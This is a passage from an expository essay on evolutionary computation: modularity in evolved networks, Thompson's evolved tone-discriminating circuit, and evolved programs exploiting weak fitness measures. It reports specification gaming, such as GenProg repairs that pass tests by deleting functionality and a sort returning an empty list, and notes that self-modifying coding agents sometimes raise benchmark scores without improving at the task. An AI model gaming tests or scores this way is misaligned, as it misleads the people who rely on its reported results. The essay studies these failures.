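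The directive covers injuries and damage to private property, but not every kind of loss. In another of Matthias's examples, an adaptive elevator leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting and loses a lot of money as a result. The directive would not compensate the executive. AIhub reports that the EU has withdrawn a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to claim compensation from people who were at fault. Such claims therefore still depend mainly on each country's law.

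## Whether evolution can be made to produce modular programs

An engineer could repair an evolved valve controller much more easily if its program came in parts with separate jobs. Genetic algorithms have a poor reputation for producing such programs. *Evolution of Modularity*, a forum post about research on the subject, calls the systems they design "decidedly not modular". It contrasts them with living things, whose organs have specific functions and whose proteins have subunits that keep working when a biologist joins them to other proteins. But living things evolved too, so the tangles in a program like Robby may come from how people set up the evolutionary run.

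Experimenters usually measure structural modularity because a computer can calculate it from a wiring diagram. A more modular structure helps the engineer only if its groups of parts also have separate functions, and not all the experiments checked this.

### The modularity score Q

To calculate the usual score, Q, one divides a network's nodes into groups. Q is the share of links that fall inside the groups, minus the share one would expect if the links joined nodes at random:

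Q = Σᵢ [lᵢ/L − (dᵢ/2L)²],

where L is the number of links in the network, lᵢ is the number inside group i, and dᵢ is the number of link ends attached to the nodes of group i.

Take two triangles joined by one link, which makes six nodes and seven links. Each triangle contains three links. Its nodes have seven link ends, six from the triangle's own links and one from the link that joins it to the other triangle. Each triangle therefore contributes 3/7 − (7/14)², or about 0.18, and Q is about 0.36. More links between the triangles reduce the score:

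| Links between the triangles | Q with each triangle as a group |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 0 |
| 9 (all possible links) | −0.10 |

Putting all the nodes in one group always gives a Q of 0. Researchers usually have a computer look for the division with the highest Q, and it can find a grouping even in a random network, so a score is most informative when compared with the scores of similar networks. Q depends only on the links, so a high score doesn't guarantee that either triangle does anything a person could describe.

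### Goals that share subgoals

The best-known attempt to evolve modules is a 2005 study by Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon, who evolved logic circuits. One of their goals was a circuit that computes

(x XOR y) AND (z XOR w).

XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first goal combined two intermediate answers with AND, and the second combined the same two answers with OR. In some runs the goal stayed the same throughout, and in others it switched back and forth between the two, a method known as modularly varying goals.

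Replacing AND with OR changes the correct output for eight of the 16 possible inputs. The first goal is true for four inputs and the second for 12. A circuit that computes one goal perfectly therefore gets half its outputs wrong after a switch. If it has a separate part for each XOR, mutation only has to change the part that combines their outputs. A nonmodular circuit may need changes in many places at once, so the descendants of modular circuits tend to recover first.

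Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) report in *The evolutionary origins of modularity* that the simulations with switching goals produced modular networks that adapted quickly, while those with fixed goals produced nonmodular networks that adapted more slowly. Selection usually acts on modularity only indirectly, but frequent switching makes this indirect selection much stronger because a lineage that adapts slowly soon falls behind.

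Switching goals can also make evolution faster. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) studied why in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, using a model simple enough to solve exactly. As an even simpler example, suppose a program outputs a·x + b·y, and evolution can change a and b. The first goal is to output 1 when x and y are both 1, so a + b must be 1. The second is to output 1 when x is 1 and y is −1, so a − b must be 1.

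Under the first goal alone, a = 0.3 and b = 0.7 is one of infinitely many perfect solutions. After a switch to the second goal, this program outputs −0.4. The smallest correction raises a by 0.7 and lowers b by 0.7, which gives a = 1 and b = 0. The new program meets both goals, so further switches don't change it, and y no longer affects the output. Testing both cases together could produce the same result in this example. Kashtan and Alon couldn't have done that, because their goals require opposite answers to the same eight inputs.

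The method doesn't always work. According to *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, a conference abstract, modular goals lead to modular structure if mutations multiply connection strengths by random numbers, but not if they add random numbers. A connection with a strength of 0.01 stays weak if mutation doubles or halves it, but adding 0.5 makes it strong again. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015) simulated gene networks with alternating targets, and modularity didn't increase under any combination of settings, even when only half the genes took part in the host-parasite contest that drove the changes.

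The method also needs a family of goals that share the right subgoals. Someone who can write down such a family has already done much of what a human programmer does when dividing a program into modules.

### Robby in changing surroundings

Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen changed Robby's surroundings during evolution. They began with a grid without edges, where a robot that leaves on one side reappears on the opposite side, then added the outer walls, and finally random obstacles. The robots learned faster, but the population often lost its diversity too early and never reached the best solution to the main task. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen give no figures for either effect.

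This suggests that changing a task can have drawbacks, but it is weak evidence about modularity. The robots' surroundings changed in a single sequence, whereas Kashtan and Alon switched repeatedly between related goals. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen also describe how fast the robots learned and their final scores, but not whether their strategies became easier to separate into parts.

Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen have a more general doubt about experiments with logic circuits. A circuit just turns inputs into an output, but Robby acts over many steps and can use its surroundings, for example by leaving a can as a marker. If the surroundings stay the same, selection favours strategies that rely on them as much as possible. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen accept that modules are the rule in the networks that control genes and metabolism in living cells. The experiments on modularity don't contradict their argument,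 because it concerns only what selection can produce.

### A cost for connections

Clune and colleagues evolved modular networks without changing the goal, by penalizing them for their connections. Similarly, a firm that pays for every metre of cable between desks has a reason to seat people who work together near each other, so few cables will run between rooms.

Their networks took eight pixels as input, four on the left and four on the right. Certain patterns counted as objects, and the network had to report whether there was an object on both sides. It could therefore evaluate each side separately and then combine the two results. The experimenters compared two kinds of selection, with 50 runs of each. Every run had a population of 1,000 networks and lasted 25,000 generations. In the first kind, a network's score was the share of the 256 possible patterns it answered correctly. In the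 second, selection also favoured networks with less wiring, measured as the sum of the squared connection lengths. The experimenters gave accuracy priority and counted wiring only a quarter of the time.

| | Accuracy only | Accuracy and wiring cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median accuracy | 98% | 100% |
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with one node that perfectly answers the left question and another the right | 0% | 39% |
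| Median generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Median generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

The adaptation figures come from extra runs and include only networks that had reached perfect accuracy on the first task. Getting 50 such networks took about three times as many runs without the wiring cost as with it.

Clune and colleagues also mapped which combinations of wiring cost and modularity allow perfect accuracy. They found perfectly accurate networks throughout the range, many with high wiring cost and low modularity, so selection for accuracy alone did not favour modules. Among the accurate networks, though, those with the lowest wiring cost were modular. For modularity to evolve, wiring cost had to affect which networks had offspring. Making mutations ten times as likely to remove a connection as to add one didn't produce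 modular networks, and neither did replacing the wiring cost with a random number.

The wiring cost often produced functional modularity, but 61 per cent of the runs with the cost did not produce a pair of nodes that perfectly solved the left and right subproblems. The function of such a node is easy to state. On another task, networks had to detect whether any four pixels were on, which requires information from all eight. The cost increased modularity here too, though less than on the original task, so a network can become more modular in structure even when its task has no separate subproblems.

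In *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015), Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues found that a connection cost can also produce the kind of intermediate levels of organisation that Robby lacks. Networks evolved with the cost became both modular and hierarchical, and they performed better and adapted faster than networks evolved without it, which did not become hierarchical even when the task was. Hierarchy helped the networks adapt even after the researchers controlled for modularity.

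Clune and colleagues write that functional modularity makes evolved networks easier to understand. This is plausible, because someone who knows that one node detects objects on the left can predict that a network for detecting objects on both sides will always output no if that node is stuck on no. But the experimenters didn't test whether people understood the modular networks better. They could have shown people modular and nonmodular networks and asked what would happen if a particular connection were missing, much as Fry, Landau and Weimer tested people's understanding of software patches.

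### Modular networks that selection misses

In *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (2010), Carlos Espinosa-Soto and Andreas Wagner (not the Wagner of Wagner and Altenberg) argue that modules also arise when a network has to do something new without losing what it could already do. Liver cells and skin cells, for example, have the same genes but use them differently.

In a model now known as Wagner's modularity problem, ten genes switch one another on and off. The network has to return to a certain pattern after random disturbances. Later it also has to return to a second pattern, in which the first five genes are the same as before and the last five are reversed. Links between the two halves are likely to make this harder, because the first half has to settle into the same state whichever state the second half is in.

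Modular networks did evolve, but they didn't take over the population. Qin, Gedeon and McKay (2018), in *Why Don't the Modules Dominate?*, studied the problem with a standard genetic algorithm and found that modular solutions were relatively rare variants. How modular the networks became also depended on details of the algorithm that have nothing to do with the task:

| Set-up | Q |
|---|---|
| No crossover | 0.20 |
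| Crossover that also swaps links between the halves | 0.29 |
| Crossover that keeps the links within each half together | 0.34 |
| The same, but always keeping the ten best networks | 0.27 |

Two equal halves with no links between them would have a Q of 0.5. The crossover that worked best requires knowing in advance where the boundary between the modules should be.

Qin and colleagues then took 40 of the fittest but least modular networks and deleted every link between the halves. Fitness rose in 24 of them. One network's score went from 0.9472 to 0.9502, the highest possible, because fitness in this model is 1 − e^(−3r) and r, the average quality of recovery, can't exceed 1.

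These better networks were only a few deletions away, and the mutation rule favoured deletions, but the algorithm didn't find them. Qin and colleagues have no full explanation. They suspect that the disturbances, which changed every generation, hid the advantage of each deletion. The advantage was also small. If parents are drawn in proportion to fitness, a network that scores 0.9502 is only 0.3 per cent more likely to be chosen than one that scores 0.9472. Using the same disturbances throughout a run didn't help, and modular networks became even rarer.

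In most of these networks, an engineer could improve the network by cutting the links between the halves. Robby's rules depend on one another too much for that, but it is worth checking whether a program works as well without its tangled connections before trying to understand them.

### Bongard's growing robots

Bongard (2002), in *Evolving Modular Genetic Regulatory Networks*, looked for modularity by disabling genes instead of counting links. Each of his simulated robots grew from a single unit, directed by a network of genes. Some genes made the body grow, others built the nervous system, and regulatory genes switched other genes on and off. Selection favoured robots that travelled a long way forward.

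Bongard took the best robot from each of 60 runs and picked out the regulatory genes that directly controlled the most nerve-building genes. He regrew each robot twice, once with these genes always off and once with them always on, and measured how much the activity of the other genes changed. If the network is modular, the changes should be large among the nerve-building genes and small among the body-building ones.

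Only two runs produced large robots that moved forward using several joints, and both had more modular gene networks than nearly all the others. Altered versions of one of these robots grew bodies much like the original's, but none of their joints moved. However, the robot with the most modular network hardly moved forward, even with the most working joints. Bongard traced the chosen genes in these three runs back to the first robots that had them and found that disabling the genes in those robots had no effect on the body. He concluded that modularity had appeared early and helped the populations succeed, because new bodies could evolve without disrupting the nerves.

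This tests functional modularity more directly than Q does, because it measures the effects of a change. But two successful runs are a small sample, and an early split between body and nerves might have accompanied success without causing it. The test also separates only the growth of the body from the growth of the nerves. It doesn't show whether the nervous system itself has separable parts, which someone would need to know to change how one leg moved.

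### Subroutines that evolve

Connection costs are hard to apply to genetic programming. In an expression tree, every symbol except the top one is attached below exactly one other symbol, so a program with 50 symbols has 49 links. Penalizing each link would therefore be the same as parsimony pressure, which makes programs shorter but gives them no way to reuse a calculation.

Koza's remedy was to let programs evolve their own subroutines, called automatically defined functions. The user decides how many subroutines a program has and how many inputs each one takes. Each program has one branch for each subroutine and a main branch that can call them. Crossover swaps code only between matching branches, so part of a subroutine never ends up in the main branch. All the branches evolve together, and the fitness function scores only the program's final output.

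Suppose the task is to find the difference in volume between two boxes, given the length, width and height of each. An evolved program might be

```
f(a, b, c) = a*b*c
main       = f(L1, W1, H1) - f(L2, W2, H2)
```

Here the subroutine calculates a volume, and the main branch subtracts one volume from the other. But the following program gives the same answers:

```
f(a, b, c) = a*b*c + a
main       = f(L1, W1, H1) - f(L2, W2, H2) - L1 + L2
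```

In the second program, f adds the length of the box to its volume, and the main branch cancels the mistake. For a box measuring 2 by 3 by 4, f gives 26 instead of 24. An engineer who corrected f would break a working program.

If the components have no side effects, a subroutine evolved as an automatically defined function is guaranteed to depend only on its inputs, affect the rest of the program only through its result, and work the same way wherever it is called. This makes each subroutine easy to find and test. But the main branch may never call it, and if it does, the subroutine's behaviour may still not make sense on its own. A length penalty would favour a tidier program, but even a short program can have a meaningless subroutine. Designers can score a subroutine separately if they know what it should do, but then they have chosen the module themselves.

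### Networks that people bred

Some of the most orderly evolved networks come from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 images and chose one or more as parents of the next 15. A small neural network drew each image by calculating every pixel's colour from its position. Visitors had no set target, so someone who began with an egg might see something like a teapot and pursue that instead.

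Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared a Picbreeder network that draws a skull with a second network trained to draw the same skull. They gave the second network the same layout but random connection strengths, then trained it by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all the strengths a little to reduce the error. The two networks' images look identical. Each neuron's output also varies from pixel to pixel, so the researchers could draw a picture of what every neuron contributes.

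In the bred network, these pictures are simple and mostly symmetrical, and some neurons correspond to recognisable features such as the eyes or the mouth. In the copy, they form a disorderly patchwork, and the two halves of the skull don't match until the last layer. Kumar and colleagues call the copy's organisation fractured, because the copy calculates the same thing separately in different places, and entangled, because it mixes things that should be independent.

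Kumar and colleagues also changed one connection at a time. In the bred skull, one connection opens and closes the mouth, and another makes the skull wink. In the copy, every change distorts the image in a meaningless way. They chose the printed examples to show both networks at their best, but they published all the others too. They examined only three Picbreeder images in depth, though an earlier study by Joost Huizinga and colleagues found that such separate controls were common on the site.

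These tests come close to measuring functional modularity, since someone who knows what the mouth connection does can predict the effect of changing it. But Kumar and colleagues judged the networks by looking at them, and didn't ask other people to predict what changes would do. That experiment would be easy, because anyone can see whether the mouth opens.

Kumar and colleagues expect evolution, like gradient descent, to produce tangled networks if it selects for a single fixed goal, so they don't take the comparison to show that evolution produces modules and gradient descent doesn't. They cite an experiment in which Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley used Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm to reproduce images from the site without people choosing the parents. The resulting networks had significantly more neurons and connections than the originals. Larger networks aren't necessarily more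 tangled, but the result suggests that the way parents were chosen mattered more than the use of evolution.

The order in which features appeared probably mattered as well. The skull's ancestors were symmetrical long before they looked like faces. A neuron that computes a bell curve gives the same output at −2 as at 2, so anything built only on that neuron is symmetrical too. Picbreeder's networks began small and grew gradually, so later features could build on such neurons. Picbreeder's users also see a whole group of offspring at once, and often keep breeding from an image because its variants look promising. An ordinary fitness function measures only how close each image is to the target, so it can't directly reward a parent for having interesting offspring.

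Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models are also fractured and entangled, but their evidence is indirect. They report, for instance, that the 2020 model GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but got the total wrong for chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake, which might mean its internal organisation had improved, or only that it had learned more cases.

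### Whether orderly networks are easier to retrain

Some of the same researchers have since tested whether orderly networks are easier to change. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) retrained networks on only part of their task and tested them on the rest. In one experiment, the task was to compute the absolute value of x, which is 3 for both 3 and −3. A network built by hand can have one connection that sets the slope for both positive and negative x, so changing it keeps the outputs for x and −x equal. The researchers took such networks, and others that had learned the function from examples, and retrained them on only positive values of x. They repeatedly moved the networks to a new slope and back, then tested them on negative values.

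The orderly networks lost substantially less of what they had learned, both in this experiment and in a similar one with Picbreeder images. This advantage depended on the change, because retraining could destroy a network's orderly structure if the new slope was too far from the old one or the new examples weren't symmetrical. So only some corrections to an orderly network are easy, and the engineer has to know which ones.

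In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) tried to produce similar order by gradient descent. They trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the first network's internal activity, and rewarded the first network for activity that was easy to reconstruct. When the first network learned to draw a Picbreeder butterfly, its neurons formed more regular patterns than those of an ordinary copy. On a small arithmetic task, the same method needed about a twelfth as much training as a standard method to solve unfamiliar problems.

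This suggests that tangles depend on the training set-up in gradient descent as well as in evolution. But regular activity isn't necessarily modular, since a network can produce neat stripes without parts that someone could change separately. Lehman and Stanley co-wrote all three papers, so the results would be more convincing if an independent group replicated them.

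## How evolved programs behave outside the conditions they were selected in

An evolved program may be easier to repair if it is modular, but engineers also want to know whether it will fail in situations nobody tested. A fitness function gives the same score to any two programs that do equally well on the tests, however much they differ on other inputs. Suppose the target is again x² + x + 1 and the test inputs are −1, 0 and 1. The program x³ + x² + 1 gets a perfect score because x³ and x are equal at all three inputs. But it gives 13 instead of 7 when x is 2, and 1,101 instead of 111 when x is 10.

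More test inputs would expose this program, but other formulas would still match the target on every test and differ from it elsewhere. Which one the search finds depends on the components the user supplied and on luck. Robby's collapse among the extra walls is a simulated example of the same problem. The most famous example in hardware is a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved at the University of Sussex in the 1990s.

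### A circuit that tells two tones apart

Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, used a field-programmable gate array, a chip with a grid of small cells. A computer can set what each cell does and which neighbours it takes signals from, so one chip can form a vast number of circuits. Thompson used a genetic algorithm to choose the 1,800 bits that configured 100 of the chip's 4,096 cells. The circuit had to distinguish two tones, of about 1 and 10 kilohertz, by outputting 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

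This is easy for a circuit with a clock or a few timing components, but Thompson provided neither, and many people thought it couldn't be done without them. A signal passes through a cell in less than five billionths of a second, while one cycle of the lower tone lasts a thousandth of a second, more than 200,000 times as long.

Thompson tested every candidate circuit on the real chip instead of in a simulation. The computer played each circuit ten half-second bursts, five of each tone in random order, and scored it by the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. With 50 candidates in each of 5,000 generations, the run took two to three weeks. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

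Although selection had used only two frequencies, Thompson's final circuit also worked well with others. It gave a steady 5 volts for every tone he tried above 4.5 kilohertz and a steady 0 volts for every tone he tried below 1.6 kilohertz.

The circuit coped less well with changes in temperature. It worked perfectly within five degrees of 31.2 °C, the range the chip had stayed in during the run. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, the output for one of the tones became unsteady. The circuit had no clock, so its timing depended entirely on the electrical properties of its components, which change with temperature.

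Thompson also loaded the circuit into a different corner of the same chip, where its fitness fell by about 7 per cent. Another member of the final population came within 0.1 per cent of perfect fitness there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. The circuit also performed worse when Thompson moved it to another chip of the same model.

### Cells with no visible connection

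To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed the outputs of as many cells as he could without changing the circuit's behaviour. This left 32 cells whose outputs could not be fixed. He had to finish the search by hand because some cells in one corner had so little effect individually that the automatic tests did not detect it, although fixing all of them noticeably worsened the circuit's behaviour.

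Signals from several of the 32 cells had no path to the output. The circuit still performed worse when Thompson held these cells' outputs constant, and much worse for one cell whose output no other cell used. He suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. Anyone who simplified the circuit from its wiring diagram would have removed them and made it perform worse.

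Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell published a fuller analysis in 1999. They found that the output changed only when an input pulse ended. Within 200 billionths of a second, the circuit responded correctly to the pulse's length, although every part they could observe had been inactive during the pulse. One part of the circuit then began to oscillate in one of two ways, depending on the pulse's length, and the rest turned the difference into a steady output. The unconnected cells lay along the path of these signals and affected their delays.

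The researchers never found out what recorded the length of the pulse. They guessed that a stray capacitance somewhere on the chip slowly gained or lost charge. Neither a computer simulation of the circuit nor a copy they built from separate small chips worked.

Some circuits behave normally for a long time and then suddenly change, and a five-second test would rarely catch this. Thompson and Layzell showed that every input pulse reset the evolved circuit to the same logical state, so it had little opportunity to drift into strange behaviour. They concluded that long-term failures of this kind were highly unlikely, even though they did not know exactly how the circuit kept time.

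Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) describes another experiment, in which Layzell tried to evolve a circuit that would produce a signal at a certain frequency. The evolved circuit instead picked up the radio hum of a nearby computer and passed it to the oscilloscope. Switching off that computer would presumably have stopped the signal.

### Selection on several chips and at several temperatures

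Thompson's remedy was to make the tests more varied. Suppose one circuit scores 100 on the first of five chips but 40 on each of the others, while a second circuit scores 80 on all five. The first circuit wins if selection uses only the first chip, but the second wins by 80 to 52 if selection uses the average over all five.

Thompson built a test apparatus called the Evolvatron. *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter, 2021) describes it as a way of exposing circuits to controlled environmental pressures during evolution. In *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998), Thompson tested this approach by continuing to evolve the final population from the tone experiment on five chips, kept at the limits of the temperature, supply voltage and other conditions he wanted the circuit to tolerate. Some robustness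 evolved in four out of five cases.

This was encouraging, but a circuit that works at both ends of a temperature range may still fail in the middle. The engineer also has to list the conditions that matter, and someone who tests different temperatures and chips might never think to test the effect of moving a nearby computer.

In *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000), Thompson and Layzell again selected circuits under varied conditions, but also supplied a steady 6-megahertz clock signal. The circuits did not have to use the clock, but the one that evolved did. A digital simulation of the evolved circuit behaved exactly like the real one, so the circuit no longer depended on physical details that such simulations leave out. Its design was still unusual, with many brief signals that a human designer would normally avoid.

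Another approach is to evolve the circuit again when conditions change. Tech Briefs reports simulations of a circuit that evolved at 27 °C to work as an AND gate, whose output is on only if both inputs are on. The gate deteriorated as the temperature rose to 180 °C, and further evolution at that temperature nearly restored it. This could be useful on a spacecraft, where nobody can replace the circuit, but the gate would work badly until a better version evolved. It may also need to evolve again when the temperature falls.

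### Badly stated goals and faulty simulators

Thompson's circuit was fragile because the tests covered too few conditions. His goal was sensible and he used no simulator, but other evolved programs can fail because the fitness function rewards the wrong thing or because a simulator models the physics incorrectly. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected 32 anecdotes in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, many of them about such failures. They chose the anecdotes from 90 submissions because they were interesting, so we can't tell from the collection how common such failures are.

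Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could walk. He scored them by their average speed over ten seconds, and they evolved into tall, rigid towers that picked up speed by falling over. A more accurate simulator wouldn't have helped, because a real tower would fall over too. The score rewarded any speed, whether or not the creature walked. Sims solved the problem by letting the creatures settle before he began measuring.

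Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft smoothly as they landed on a carrier, without too much stress on the plane or the pilot. The goal was reasonable, but because of an arithmetic error in his simulator, programs with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once. They applied so much force that the number became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress.

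An engineer can distinguish these cases by asking whether a candidate would still get the same score if someone built it. Sims's towers would, so he had to change what he measured. Feldt had to correct the simulator instead, because his brakes would wreck a real plane.

Some measurements also leave out part of a goal that seems too obvious to mention. Whitley and colleagues wanted a circuit that pulsed at a chosen frequency, so they counted its pulses for one second and rewarded counts close to the target, regardless of whether the pulses were evenly spaced. One run produced a circuit that got the maximum score but pulsed at irregular intervals, and later measurements differed from the target by as much as 100 pulses a second.

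### GenProg's repairs

GenProg uses genetic programming to repair faulty software. It deletes, copies and moves statements in a human-written program and scores each altered version by the number of tests it passes. In 2012 its developers reported that it had repaired 55 of 105 bugs in large open-source programs.

Zichao Qi, Fan Long, Sara Achour and Martin Rinard examined these repairs in 2015, in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. They found that the scripts used to judge many of the repairs checked whether a program finished normally, and not whether its output was right. Once they checked the output properly, most of the successes disappeared:

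| Result | Number of bugs |
|---|---|
| Attempted | 105 |
| Reported as repaired | 55 |
| At least one repair passed all the tests | 18 |
| At least one repair was correct | 2 |

GenProg often produced several repairs for the same bug. Of the 110 that passed all the tests, 104 had the same effect as a single change that removed functionality. For example, if a program crashes when it opens a certain kind of image, deleting the code that opens such images will stop the crash. The repair passes as long as no test requires the program to open one correctly. Some of the repairs introduced security holes.

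Qi and colleagues then wrote Kali, a much simpler system that can only remove functionality. Kali found at least as many correct repairs as GenProg had, so GenProg's elaborate search had gained very little over deleting code, at least on these bugs.

In an extreme case described by Lehman and colleagues, GenProg had to repair a faulty sorting program and produced one that always returned an empty list. This passed the tests, which checked only whether the output was in order. They report that better tests or restrictions on what programs may do eventually led to proper repairs. But someone has to notice the loophole first, which is easy when the output is always empty and much harder when a large program has lost one rarely used feature.

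### Bin-packing rules on unfamiliar items

Researchers have since found similar limits in rules that language models helped to evolve. In *Beyond the Hype* (2025), Kevin Sim, Quentin Renau and Emma Hart tested such rules for bin packing on a wide range of benchmark problems. Most generalised poorly, while simple, long-established rules such as BestFit generalised much better. Herrmann and Pallez cite these tests as evidence that many of the evolved rules overfit, meaning they do well on the examples used to select them but badly on others.

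FunSearch's rule c12, which never leaves a gap of 8 to 21 units in a bin, shows how this happens. It evolved on items of at least 20 units, but suppose items of 70, 65 and 15 units arrive, in that order, and each bin holds 150 units:

| Item | BestFit | c12 |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | opens bin 1 | opens bin 1 |
| 65 | bin 1, leaving 15 | opens bin 2 |
| 15 | bin 1, which is now full | bin 1, leaving 65 |
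| Bins used | 1 | 2 |

The last item is smaller than any that c12 handled during evolution. The rule still avoids a gap of 15 units, even though such a gap is now useful.

Sim and colleagues also evolved problems on which each rule beat the others, and used them to map where each rule worked well. They found that the evolved rules tended to excel only in small areas of this map, and questioned whether the gains were worth the considerable effort of producing the rules.

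A specialised rule such as c12 may still save money for a warehouse that only packs items of 20 to 100 units, provided somebody checks that the item sizes haven't changed. The warehouse could return to BestFit as soon as smaller items began to arrive.

### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

Recent work uses evolution to improve coding agents, which consist of a language model and a program that lets the model read files, edit them and run tests. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues had such agents modify their own programs while the language model stayed the same. They scored each new version on programming tasks and kept an archive of earlier versions, any of which could become the parent of a new version.

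After 80 rounds, the best agent's success rate had risen from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source projects, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The changes included better tools for viewing and editing files, and a procedure for producing several solutions and choosing among them.

These improvements carried over to some new conditions. The evolved agent still beat the original when Zhang and colleagues switched both agents to a different language model, and an agent selected on Python tasks also improved in other languages. This makes sense because a better way to edit files helps with almost any programming task, while c12's preference for certain gaps is useful only with certain items.

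However, the new conditions were still programming tasks with tests. An agent's success on them doesn't establish how it would behave if a user gave it vague instructions or access to a company's live database. Researchers have also found that such agents sometimes raise a score without improving at the task the score was meant to measure.

Another 2025 paper, *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that an agent's current score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will become. The researchers therefore judged an agent partly by its descendants' scores. Their method produced better agents with less computing time, and the agents also did well with other language models and on other sets of programming tasks. But the method still relied on benchmark scores, so choosing the right tasks was still necessary.

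### What the remedies achieved

Engineers can correct an inflated score by retesting the selected agent on tasks held out during selection. Suppose 80 equally good agents each attempt 200 tasks, with a 50% chance of success on each. The standard error of each score is about 3.5 percentage points, so luck alone will typically put the highest-scoring agent eight or nine points above its true ability. Held-out tasks remove this advantage. Zhang and colleagues reported a 30-point improvement on SWE-bench, far more than this kind of luck would explain.

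In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Edward Smith, Earl Barr and colleagues used independent tests to evaluate GenProg and a similar system on small programs written by students. The repairs were unlikely to increase the share of these tests that a program passed. If a program already passed most of its tests, the systems were about as likely to break something as to fix it. Repairs were better when the tests used during selection covered more of the program.

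Held-out tests thus revealed the problem, but they didn't improve the repairs. They also reveal failures only under the conditions they cover. Testing c12 on a thousand new lists with the usual lengths and item sizes would not have revealed its trouble with small items. Once engineers use held-out scores to choose among programs, those tests become part of the selection process, and the engineers need a new set.

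Evolving programs under varied conditions can improve them, as it did for Thompson's circuits, but it takes longer unless engineers can run the tests in parallel.

Changing the test cases during a run has had mixed results. It worked well in another experiment from Lehman and colleagues' collection, in which simulated agents had to learn which objects were safe to eat. At first, safe and poisonous objects always alternated, so networks evolved that alternated between eating and refusing regardless of what the objects were. The experimenters easily fixed this by randomising the order. Hillis's evolving test lists also produced better sorting networks than random lists did.

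But changing the tests didn't work when Julian Miller and Peter Thomson tried to evolve a circuit that multiplies two three-bit numbers. There are only 64 possible pairs of inputs, yet circuits evolved on a fixed selection of these pairs didn't multiply correctly in general, and neither did circuits tested on a new random selection in every generation. Miller and Thomson had more success with square roots when the missing cases affected only the least significant digits, since the answers could then be slightly wrong and still be useful. Changing the tests therefore works better if a program that does well on some cases is likely to do at least fairly well on similar ones.

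### Whether a modular program would fail too

Several of these failures had little to do with nonmodularity. GenProg's repairs changed modular programs that people had written, and most amounted to one deletion that any programmer could understand. c12 is a short list of separate cases, and someone can change the priority of one gap without altering the others. Both failed because the tests left out something important. Smith and colleagues also found that novice programmers overfitted to their tests, and that the automatic systems did no worse.

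A circuit's behaviour can depend on the particular chip it runs on even when its design is easy to understand. Whitley and colleagues built a simple oscillator by hand, in which a signal passed through 96 blocks of a chip one after another. On four chips of the same model, at the same room temperature, it ran at between 9.37 and 9.91 megahertz, a difference of nearly 6 per cent. The frequency varied because the circuit, like Thompson's, had no clock and relied on the natural speed of its components.

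Design rules can prevent some of these failures. In ordinary digital circuits, engineers let signals settle before the next clock tick, so small differences between components don't affect the result. They also limit how parts of the circuit may interact. Thompson deliberately left out both rules, and he wasn't surprised that the circuit wasn't modular, since nothing in the encoding favoured modules. Without these rules, the circuit could both become tangled and depend on its chip, so the two problems occurred together without one necessarily causing the other.

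Nonmodularity makes such failures harder to foresee and correct. Someone who reads c12 and knows why it avoids certain gaps can predict that smaller items will cause trouble, and can change the relevant cases. Nobody could have predicted from Thompson's wiring diagram how the circuit would behave at 43 °C, and he adapted it to another region of the chip by evolving it further rather than by adjusting a component.

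Experimenters could test whether nonmodularity also makes failures more common by evolving modular and nonmodular programs on the same tests until their scores are equal, then comparing them in new conditions without further evolution. Clune and colleagues' networks would be suitable, but the existing results show only that the modular ones adapt faster to a new goal. They may still fail just as badly as the nonmodular ones when conditions first change.
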